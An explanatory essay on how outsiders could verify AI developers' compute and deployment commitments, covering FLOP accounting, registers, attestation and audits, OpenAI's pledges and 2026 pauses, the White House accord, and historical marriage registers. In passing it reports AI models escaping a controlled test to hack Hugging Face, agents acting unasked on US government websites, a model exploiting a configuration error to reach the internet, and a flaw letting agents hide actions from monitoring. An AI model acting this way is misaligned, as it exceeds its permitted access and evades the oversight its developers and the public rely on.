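# Verifying AI compute and deployment commitments through registration and attestation

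## What compute and deployment commitments are, and what it takes to check them

A compute commitment is an AI developer's promise about how it will use its computing power, or "compute". A deployment commitment is a promise about when, and on what terms, it will put a model to use. A company may promise to train no model above a certain size, to reserve part of its compute for safety research, to pause training for some weeks, or to withhold a finished model until its protections improve. Most of these promises are informal, and people outside the company have few ways to check them. Registration would give outsiders a record kept by a third party, and attestation would give them a signed statement from a person or device able to observe the relevant activity.

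In a recent example, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said it would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its latest model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes this and other measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. They are meant to achieve pacing, which is deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability.

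### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a computer chip that efficiently performs the arithmetic AI models require. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparison. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a hierarchy in which the chip sits on a circuit board with its memory, several boards fill a server, racks of connected servers make up a cluster, and a data centre houses the clusters. A workload is any program that runs on this equipment. Developers often rent the equipment rather than own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry.

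Training produces a model by gradually adjusting its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) on thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. Deployment is external when customers get access and internal when the developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write code for its successor. Internal deployment can go on for months before anyone outside the company hears of it. Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to work that customers never see. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

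The common unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that go into it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts an H100 at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose a run gets 40% of that. Ten thousand chips working for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, then perform:

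10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The same run comes to 21.6 million GPU-hours (10,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours), where a GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. A cloud provider's invoices can show GPU-hours, but legal thresholds are set in FLOP. Converting between them requires the 40% utilization rate, which the operator knows but others have to guess.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. The run above crosses the EU threshold on its 29th day. Reaching California's threshold would take the same cluster about 289 days, or the company would need about 32,000 chips to reach it in 90 days.

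This is a small cluster by 2026 standards. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the company's own disclosure of its data centres' electric power. The 10,000 chips would be 0.6% of that, and the whole fleet, at the same 40% utilization, could in principle finish the 90-day job in 13 hours. So a run large enough to matter in law can use a very small share of a company's compute.

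People worry about what AI models can do, but compute is easier to verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, whereas outsiders could check, now or soon, how much compute is used and how it is divided between training and inference. Large clusters leave a physical footprint, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. However, compute is only a proxy for capability, and recent promises rely on it less. Amodei would rather set limits at capability thresholds than cap compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI wants a cap on how far a superintelligence may surpass people, and proposes to track progress by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate that measure differently,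 according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Verifying a limit of that kind would first require an agreed test.

### What each promise requires someone to observe

| Commitment | Example | What someone has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | No training run above 10^26 FLOP | Every run on every chip the company can use |
| Share | 20% of compute for safety research | The safety workloads, and all the others too |
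| Pause | No pretraining before January | All large workloads until that date |
| Delay before deployment | No use of a new model in capabilities research for 14 days | The day training ended, and each use of the model after it |
| Standing safeguard | A filter against weapons questions stays on | The system that customers actually reach, all the time |

Compute ceilings and pauses are negative claims, and verifying them requires completeness, meaning that nothing relevant is missing from the record. A company that says it trained nothing above 10^26 FLOP could produce ten thousand accurate records of small runs and still have left one large run unrecorded. Showing that something was done is easier. A company that says it tested a model for dangerous abilities can settle the matter with one good record that gives the date, the model, the result and the name of a credible person who was there.

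Shavit proposes showing that no forbidden run took place partly by identifying the runs that did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the general method "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, and a verifier checks it. The company then demonstrates that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose the 10,000-chip cluster is under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. It can supply 21.6 million GPU-hours in 90 days. The company declares workloads that account for 18 million of those hours, and the verifier confirms them all. At 40% utilisation, the remaining 3.6 million hours amount to 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the ceiling.

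That apparent proof is rather fragile. The leftover hours would yield 1.3 × 10^25 at full utilisation, which a real run would be unlikely to reach but a suspicious verifier may have to assume. Even at 40%, the leftovers of two successive quarters add up to slightly more than 10^25, and a training run can continue from one quarter into the next. The company would therefore have to account for well over five-sixths of its hours.

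And this covers only the chips on the list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) distinguishes proving that no undeclared workload ran on a known cluster from preventing undeclared hardware, and addresses only the first. Shavit likewise acknowledges that his guarantee covers only the chips that the owner lets the verifier monitor, because some chips would have to be exempt from logging.

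A commitment to spend a share of compute on something is only partly a positive claim, because checking it requires a complete count of the company's compute as well as records of enough of the promised work. Suppose a company promises 20% for safety research and produces good records of 4.32 million GPU-hours of it on the example cluster, exactly a fifth of the total. If the company also secretly rents a second cluster of the same size for other work, the true share is 10%, even though every record is accurate. At Anthropic, a visitor couldn't check the share by counting safety chips in one room and commercial chips in another, because the company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to a filing examined by Tom's Hardware.

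Pauses are also hard to define. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its delay, so its chips are not idle. An inspector who found them running in December could not have told from that whether the company was keeping its commitment. The commitment would first need to include a definition of pretraining and a limit on the size of experiments.

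Anthropic has also said that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety work may go ahead, according to UA.News. To check this, a verifier has to know the purpose of an internal job, which is harder to observe than the job's size or a product's release date. If a company commits to keeping safeguards always on, a single test proves little about the rest of the year. An outside evaluator also has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out.

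### Registration, attestation, witness and audit

Registration means entering a fact in a record kept by someone other than the party concerned. Attestation is a signed statement that something is true, from a person or device able to observe it. A witness is a person or device, independent of the party making the claim, that observes the act itself. For example, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor outside the chip to tell training from permitted work by the current the chip drew. An audit is an outsider's examination of records against evidence that ends in a stated opinion.

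The differences are clearest in a single case, such as a company's claim that it stopped a training run on 1 November and has not resumed it.

Suppose it files this with a public agency that keeps a register of large runs. The entry proves that the company made the statement, and when. This is useful because the company can no longer move the date or give a different account to somebody else, and the law can penalise a false filing. If the company also had to register the run before it began, the agency would have a record of the planned size and dates. No such record exists for Anthropic's delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original November date. But registration does not show that a statement is true, because the agency has not inspected the chips.

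An auditor's signature proves that an outsider compared the company's records with other evidence, such as the cloud provider's invoices, the power bills and the dates on saved copies of the model, and formed the opinion that the run had stopped. An auditor can also judge whether a "new experiment" that started on 3 November from the old run's weights is the old run under another name, which neither a register nor a chip can do. But auditors usually arrive afterwards and work largely from documents the company produced. Their opinion also covers only the period up to a cut-off date, so the company could restart the run the next day.

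A chip's signed log is attestation by a device. Suppose the chip periodically records a fingerprint (a short code that identifies the data without revealing it) of the weights in its memory, and signs the record with a key that its owner cannot use. The log could then show that this chip was working on the run on 31 October and that no later record contains any trace of the run. This is the closest of the three to first-hand observation, but it covers only that chip. The company could copy the weights to another cluster and continue the run there, and the first cluster's log would still be accurate. The log is also reliable only while the owner cannot tamper with the chip, and Shavit thinks that no chip can be relied on to withstand tampering by an owner with unlimited physical access.

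*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about how a developer trained a model, including when the run started and ended, and uses a fingerprint to tie them to one model file. A customer can then be sure that nobody has altered the claims or attached them to a different model. But if the developer's own system signs them, the customer still has only the developer's word for when the run ended.

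The second cluster defeats all three kinds of evidence unless somebody knows how many chips the company has.

### Who has to be convinced

The verifier is whoever must be convinced, and verifiers differ greatly in what they can demand. The question of verification entered the AI field largely through *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an April 2020 report. In it, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that AI companies had adopted non-binding ethics principles, and that outsiders were poorly placed to tell whether a company followed them. They argued that passengers trust an aircraft mainly because of the technologies, laws and institutions behind it, rather than the manufacturer's publicity. They asked for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. Their ten recommendations included outside audits, audit trails,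 secure hardware, and a trial in which a laboratory would measure the compute of a single project in great detail. They conceded that some important claims cannot be verified.

Brundage and colleagues pose their questions from the viewpoints of a user, a regulator, an academic and a rival developer. The developer asks whether its competitors will follow good practice or cut corners to get ahead, which is the question any pacing commitment raises.

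Customers have the least power to investigate. Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model cannot confirm which model answered, and the provider could be using a cheaper one. A contract and an outside auditor's report will probably be enough for most customers, since they can switch providers. The voluntary accord that six technology companies have signed with the White House would supply evidence of about this quality. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. However, the auditor would examine the safety of models, and the company being audited would hire it.

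A regulator can compel a company to keep records and punish it for false ones. That threat makes the records more credible, so the regulator can accept documents that someone without those powers should not. Anthropic had already mentioned its delay in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, and even Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A competing company lacks these powers, so it has to rely on a regulator or on an auditor whom both sides accept.

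Rival states have no court to enforce commitments between them. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply, and wants a system that could withstand government hackers. States have accepted intrusive checks before. Under the START treaties, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists chips that detect tampering, joint examination of hardware and software for secret backdoors, and tighter supply-chain security. Some experts cited by the board think hardware could meet that standard with two years of work and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

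## Why informal AI commitments are hard to check

Most of the commitments that AI companies have made so far are hard to check, usually because of how the company worded its promise and what it published afterwards, so tamper-proof chips would do little to verify them.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that would work on the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

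The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said it never received close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

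The reports about the team are probably right. The sources agree on the main point, and Leike complained publicly that his group had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But it is hard to say whether the company broke its promise, because OpenAI never defined the quantity it had pledged. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

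Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. On the most generous reading of its commitment, 20,000 of them would be used on the problem for four years, for a total of 80,000 chip-years. If the commitment meant 5% of the chips each year, the total would be 20,000 chip-years. OpenAI could also reach 20,000 by providing 1,000 chips for three years and 17,000 in the fourth. On that schedule, OpenAI would have been keeping its commitment even if the team had only 1% of the compute after ten months.

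The pledge was for a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so if its fleet then grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total. A reported share of 1–2% is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator. OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, rather than to the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted the compute they used for safety work towards the total, even after disbanding Superalignment.

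A checkable pledge would have needed a number of GPU-hours, a timetable and a rule for deciding which projects count, all of which could have been stated in one paragraph.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, and to report what their models can and cannot do. Neither the companies nor the White House specified what evidence would show that a company had done these things.

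Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore had to write their own test for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned phrases from the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. Weight security, for instance, has three: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They gave a point for each indicator if the documents were sufficient to show that the company had met it.

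| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. It would be a mistake to conclude that companies kept about half their promises, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish anything of the kind. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on weight security, and a company that protects its weights well has some reason not to describe how. (The researchers give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The company scores they describe fit the lower figure.)

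Some of the points are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because the half that made no models that generate either got credit anyway. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research, although it disbanded its Superalignment team seven months before the scoring period ended. The researchers chose to credit any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct worked against the commitment.

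Two members of Wang and colleagues' team independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would have agreed roughly half the time, because about half the final scores awarded a point. The researchers traced much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments and settled it by discussion. A company that disliked its score could reasonably have disputed many of the marks.

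The set of models that the commitments covered also changed. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the earlier wording, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leaders might never have had a model that the commitments covered.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

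A pause is simpler to define than "advancing safety research", but outsiders still have to find out what has stopped. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and four services that OpenAI did not name. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

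Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

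OpenAI announced a second pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had taken actions on US government websites that nobody had asked for. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

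An outsider would need at least five pieces of information to confirm either pause. The table lists what OpenAI's August post and the press reports on the September pause provide.

| What an outsider needs | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Partly: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, with no list of runs | Partly: reinforcement learning and internal use of "frontier models", with no list |
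| Start | No date | Two conflicting dates |
| Baseline: what the chips would otherwise have done | No | No |
| Use of the freed chips | Partly: smaller runs and evaluations, no amounts | Partly: tests of OpenAI's own defences, no amounts |
| End | Length given, no date | 1 October, announced 22 days later |

Public accounts of OpenAI's September training pause disagree about when it began and why. The Los Angeles Times dated the decision to 25 September, which would make the pause six days long. OpenAI later said it lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which would put the start around the 20th. Both dates could be right if OpenAI stopped some work on the 20th and more on the 25th, but outsiders have no record that would settle the question. The Los Angeles Times connected the pause to the government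 websites, while OpenAI later blamed a research model that had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.

The first pause is also hard to date. The Los Angeles Times put it in July, after the Hugging Face attack. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research clusters with the ability to execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. But OpenAI's post describes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning as a separate measure and gives no date for it.

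The baseline matters because the effect of a pause depends on how much work was planned for that period. If OpenAI had scheduled little reinforcement learning for those two weeks in August, stopping it delayed almost no work. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no original schedule to compare with the new one. Its post does estimate that the expanded monitoring of its models uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, so the company can evidently quantify some effects of its security measures.

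A pause also does not necessarily delay the finished model. Suppose the 90-day run on the 10,000-chip cluster from the previous section stops for two weeks at the halfway point. The company then has 31 days to do 45 days of work. If the run speeds up in proportion to the number of chips, about 14,500 chips would still finish it on the original date. The stoppage also frees 3.36 million GPU-hours, which the company could use to pretrain another model, since the August pause covered only reinforcement learning. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either, but an outsider with the published facts could not rule out either one.

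Outside evaluators could not fully check OpenAI's repairs either. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for safety, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. This lack of verification is one argument for stationing evaluators inside the companies permanently.

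### Policies that a company can rewrite

OpenAI's "Critical" level comes from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the abilities the company considers dangerous and the safeguards they call for. OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it. In a 2025 update, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections (Rodriguez, 2026, podcast episode). It began a larger revision in August 2026, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the 18th, 11 days after the finding about Astra.

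OpenAI had respectable reasons to revise its rules. A company that could never do so would be unable to correct its early mistakes. Much of the document dates from 2023, when such risks were still theoretical, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The changes OpenAI described in August mostly made the rules stricter, for example by monitoring every use of Astra with tools.

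A company that can tighten its own rules can also loosen them, and either change makes compliance hard to judge. Suppose a company promises in January not to release any model above a certain danger level. In June it builds one, in July it rewrites the definition of the level, and in August it releases the model. It has complied with the policy in force on the day of release but violated the one in force when it started training. Rodriguez complains that each company sets its own limits, grades its own models against them and can change them whenever it likes. To check compliance, someone would need dated copies of every version of the policy and a rule for which version governs which model. At present, the company decides which versions to keep and which one applies.

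Another weakness of the 2025 clause is that it makes OpenAI's safeguards depend on what its competitors do, which OpenAI can only partly see. OpenAI would notice a competitor's public release, but it might not notice that the competitor was using a dangerous model internally, or that the model had protections the competitor chose not to describe.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) The accord fits on one page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not visibly sign, according to AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which reprints the full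 text.

The signatories agreed that each company should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
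- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and sees that the company fixes any problems

They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and said it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. The text contains no deadline, no requirement to publish the auditors' findings, and no penalty. When a reporter asked Trump whether the accord was binding, he answered, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

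The accord's central weakness is that the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A company with undemanding controls that work perfectly would get a good report. Financial auditors can compare a company's books with accounting standards that someone else wrote, but the accord includes no equivalent. It also has no provisions on how much compute a company uses, or on pauses, so an auditor who followed it exactly would not have had to examine either of OpenAI's.

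Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to fill in some of these details. The companies are to form the internal team and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December, which is also the deadline for hiring the auditor. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same date, according to CNA. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. It is unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one set for all the companies or a separate set for each.

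Mowshowitz expects the companies to comply, because the steps are basic and no executive would want to admit to skipping them. He sees more value in the promise to meet and set standards, which he thinks gives the companies practical protection against antitrust suits if they cooperate on safety. That seems fair, though the accord doesn't waive any law. He is less impressed by the board committees. OpenAI already had one before the Hugging Face attack, he writes, and it either wasn't told what it needed to know or failed to act.

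### When the government's criteria are unwritten

When commitments are informal, a company can also be unable to show that it has done what the government wanted. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for the government to examine the most advanced models before their public release. Dean Ball, who previously worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that this was in effect licensing. He points out that within weeks the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, over security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then appeared to be available only to a small group of American companies, at the government's request.

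Ball complains that nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to get approval, though he considers the security concerns legitimate and does not object to government involvement in itself. The testing programme was classified, so any standard might remain secret even once it existed. He also describes a shortage of expertise. The new head of the government's AI testing centre had lost his job within days, and the centre's staff were reportedly under orders to stop work. The uncertainty was expensive for companies because they recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

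Ball's opening disclaimer that his views are not OpenAI's suggests some connection to the company, and the industry has an obvious interest in his conclusion. The two restrictions in one month support the claim that the programme was not really voluntary. His prediction that officials would refuse every general release until a standard existed is harder to assess. OpenAI has since released Astra, but outsiders cannot tell from the release alone what test the model passed, if any.

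Without a published requirement, a company can't prove that it complied, and the public can't tell whether officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike. Ball compares the situation to that of the cryptocurrency industry earlier in the decade, when even committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement.

### Why unobserved restraint is hard to sustain

Rodriguez argues that even if every AI company sincerely wanted to slow down, none would want to go first, because each week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and take its customers, investors and researchers. A small model with illustrative numbers can make the argument more exact.

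Two companies each decide whether to hold back or carry on. Each gains 3 a week if both hold back and 1 if both carry on. If only one carries on, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. When neither can see what the other is doing, each gains more by carrying on: 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. So both carry on and gain 1 each, although both would prefer to hold back and gain 3 each.

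Now suppose the two companies agree to hold back for 12 weeks, but both will go back to racing if either discovers a breach. A company that keeps the agreement gains 36 in total. A company that cheats gains 4 a week until its rival finds out and 1 a week after that. If discovery takes *d* weeks, the cheater's total is 4*d* + (12 − *d*), or 12 + 3*d*. This exceeds 36 only if the cheating stays hidden for more than eight weeks, so the companies don't need perfect observation as long as they can detect a breach within that time.

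How quickly cheating must be detected depends on what a secret lead is worth, and automation may be raising that value. OpenAI reports that its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers put in. Rodriguez reasons that if AI takes over more of the research, a month's head start could turn into several months' progress. If the lone company's weekly gain rises from 4 to 6, cheating pays once it stays hidden for just under five weeks. OpenAI did not announce its October restart for about three weeks. It had no agreement to break, but a rival that had stopped in return would have spent those three weeks unaware that OpenAI had restarted.

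In the model, each company would most like to be the only one still racing. Some executives may not want that. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, and someone who believes the race could end in catastrophe might value a lone lead at 2, below the 3 from joint restraint. Holding back is then the better choice if the rival is more likely than not to do the same. Each company still needs a reason to believe its rival will hold back, and a public promise gives a stronger reason if others can check it.

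Companies sometimes hold back without any such assurance, as OpenAI did in August and Anthropic is doing now. These pauses and delays have lasted days or weeks. A company that expected to lose ground every week would find a year-long pause much harder to justify to its investors.

### Where reputation is enough

Informal promises have the advantages of speed and flexibility. OpenAI stopped some of its riskier research immediately after the Hugging Face attack, while a legislature would have needed months to require it. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and follow similar practices in countries with different laws. A company that cares about its reputation also has a reason to keep its word without a regulator.

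This works best for promises about things that people outside the company can see. If a developer promises not to sell a model before March, its customers and competitors will know at once if it does. Commercial interest also helps. All 16 companies in the White House scoring reported what their models could do, presumably because doing so helps sell the models. Sharing non-public information with the government brings in no customers, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented arrangements for it.

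Employees are almost the only people who can see how an AI company divides its compute and what it deploys internally. The shortfall in the 20% pledge became public after ten months, through people who spoke only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Kahn reports that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company or acknowledged that the clause existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

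Reputational pressure did work quickly in that episode. After the news site Vox reported on the exit terms, Altman publicly called them embarrassing and promised to correct them. The company could not plausibly dispute what the terms were, because they were in writing and former employees had signed them, but nobody had a similar document for the 20% commitment.

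## How registration replaced informal agreements in marriage, treaties, whaling and credit derivatives

OpenAI's former employees could prove their exit terms because they held signed copies. In other fields, people had to create such evidence deliberately, after informal arrangements let someone deny an agreement or hide a breach. Churches and parliaments did this for marriage, the League of Nations for treaties, whaling countries for their catches, and financial regulators for credit derivatives (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults).

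The rules differed most in the penalty for not registering. Lawmakers can deny an unregistered agreement legal force, or they can let it stand and fine whoever failed to register it. The choice affects who has a reason to register and whether anyone needs to catch those who don't.

### Marriage

In the medieval Catholic Church, a man and a woman could marry by exchanging consent, without a priest or witnesses. The marriage was binding, but either of them could later deny it. The Council of Trent, an assembly of bishops, described the usual result in its 1563 decree Tametsi (reprinted in translation in the Ames Foundation's *Sample Statutes and Homologations*). A man would marry one woman secretly, leave her, and marry another publicly. The Church regarded the first woman as his wife but could not help her, because it "does not judge what is hidden".

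The Church had always forbidden secret marriages but recognised them once they took place. Tametsi ended that recognition by making a marriage valid only if the couple married before two or three witnesses and their parish priest, or a priest whom he or the bishop had authorised. The priest normally had to announce the wedding on three feast days beforehand, so that anyone who knew of an obstacle could come forward. He also had to keep a book recording the names of the couple and the witnesses, the date and the place.

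The priest had a duty to record the marriage in the book, but under the decree the marriage was valid without the entry. If he forgot to write it, the witnesses could still confirm the marriage.

Tametsi took effect in each parish thirty days after its first publication there, so it did not apply where nobody published it. France refused to publish it, and its kings made their own rules. An ordinance of 1579 required four witnesses and a register. Another, in 1629, stopped judges from accepting any proof of marriage except writing, which had previously been only a back-up. Villagers of "low or vile condition" could still rely on the testimony of at least six close relatives. In 1639, Louis XIII complained that families still undermined the rules by forgiving children who had married without permission, and he ordered prosecutors to pursue abductors even when no relative complained.

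Protestant England did not adopt the decree. Its church law required either banns (announcements on three Sundays) or a licence, and a wedding in the parish church of the bride or groom. But a couple who ignored these rules were still married, as Probert and D'Arcy Brown (2008) explain in *The impact of the Clandestine Marriages Act*. Clergymen imprisoned in the Fleet, a London debtors' prison, made a living by marrying such couples. Surviving registers record 3,547 Fleet weddings in 1720 and 5,551 in 1740, and one historian estimates that by the 1740s they made up more than half of London's marriages. The people who sold the ceremonies kept these registers, and some would backdate an entry for a fee. The official registers had gaps too. Ministers were supposed to enter the week's marriages every Sunday but rarely did, according to *Marriage and Banns Registers 1754–1812*.

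Parliament passed the *Act for the Better Preventing of Clandestine Marriage* in 1753, during what Rogers (2023), in *The Marriage Act of 1753*, describes as a moral panic about penniless adventurers running off with young heiresses. Under the Act, a marriage was void unless it took place in a church or chapel that customarily published banns, and after banns or with a licence. Only the Archbishop of Canterbury could license a wedding elsewhere. A clergyman who knowingly broke these rules faced 14 years' transportation to America. The Act also stopped church courts from forcing people to honour private promises to marry.

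Parliament designed the new registers so that tampering would show. Churchwardens had to number the pages and rule them with evenly spaced lines, and ministers had to fill the lines in order, which made it hard to remove a leaf or add a backdated wedding. The minister, the couple and two witnesses all signed the entry immediately after the ceremony. Anyone who forged an entry, or destroyed a register to undo a marriage, could be hanged.

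As in Tametsi, a missing entry did not undo the marriage. The Act voided weddings held in the wrong place or without banns or licence, but Probert and D'Arcy Brown note that a breach of the registration rules had no effect on validity. After a wedding by banns, nobody had to prove that the couple had lived in the parish, and the Act barred courts from hearing evidence that they hadn't. Clergymen largely took addresses on trust, so some entries must have been false, but a husband could not use a false address to have the marriage declared void.

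Historians disagree about how well the Act worked. John Gillis argued that large parts of the population ignored it. Probert and D'Arcy Brown tested this by taking couples known from other evidence and looking for their weddings. In Kilsby, a Northamptonshire weaving parish, they found 100 pairs of parents who had children baptised in the 20 years after the Act took effect. The Kilsby register recorded marriages for 44 of the pairs, and registers in neighbouring parishes recorded another 11. These local registers alone would have suggested that just over half had complied. A search of county-wide and national indexes found another 31 marriages, many in distant parishes, bringing the total to 86. Of the remaining 14 pairs, nine had a child whom the register described as illegitimate, and five were unexplained.

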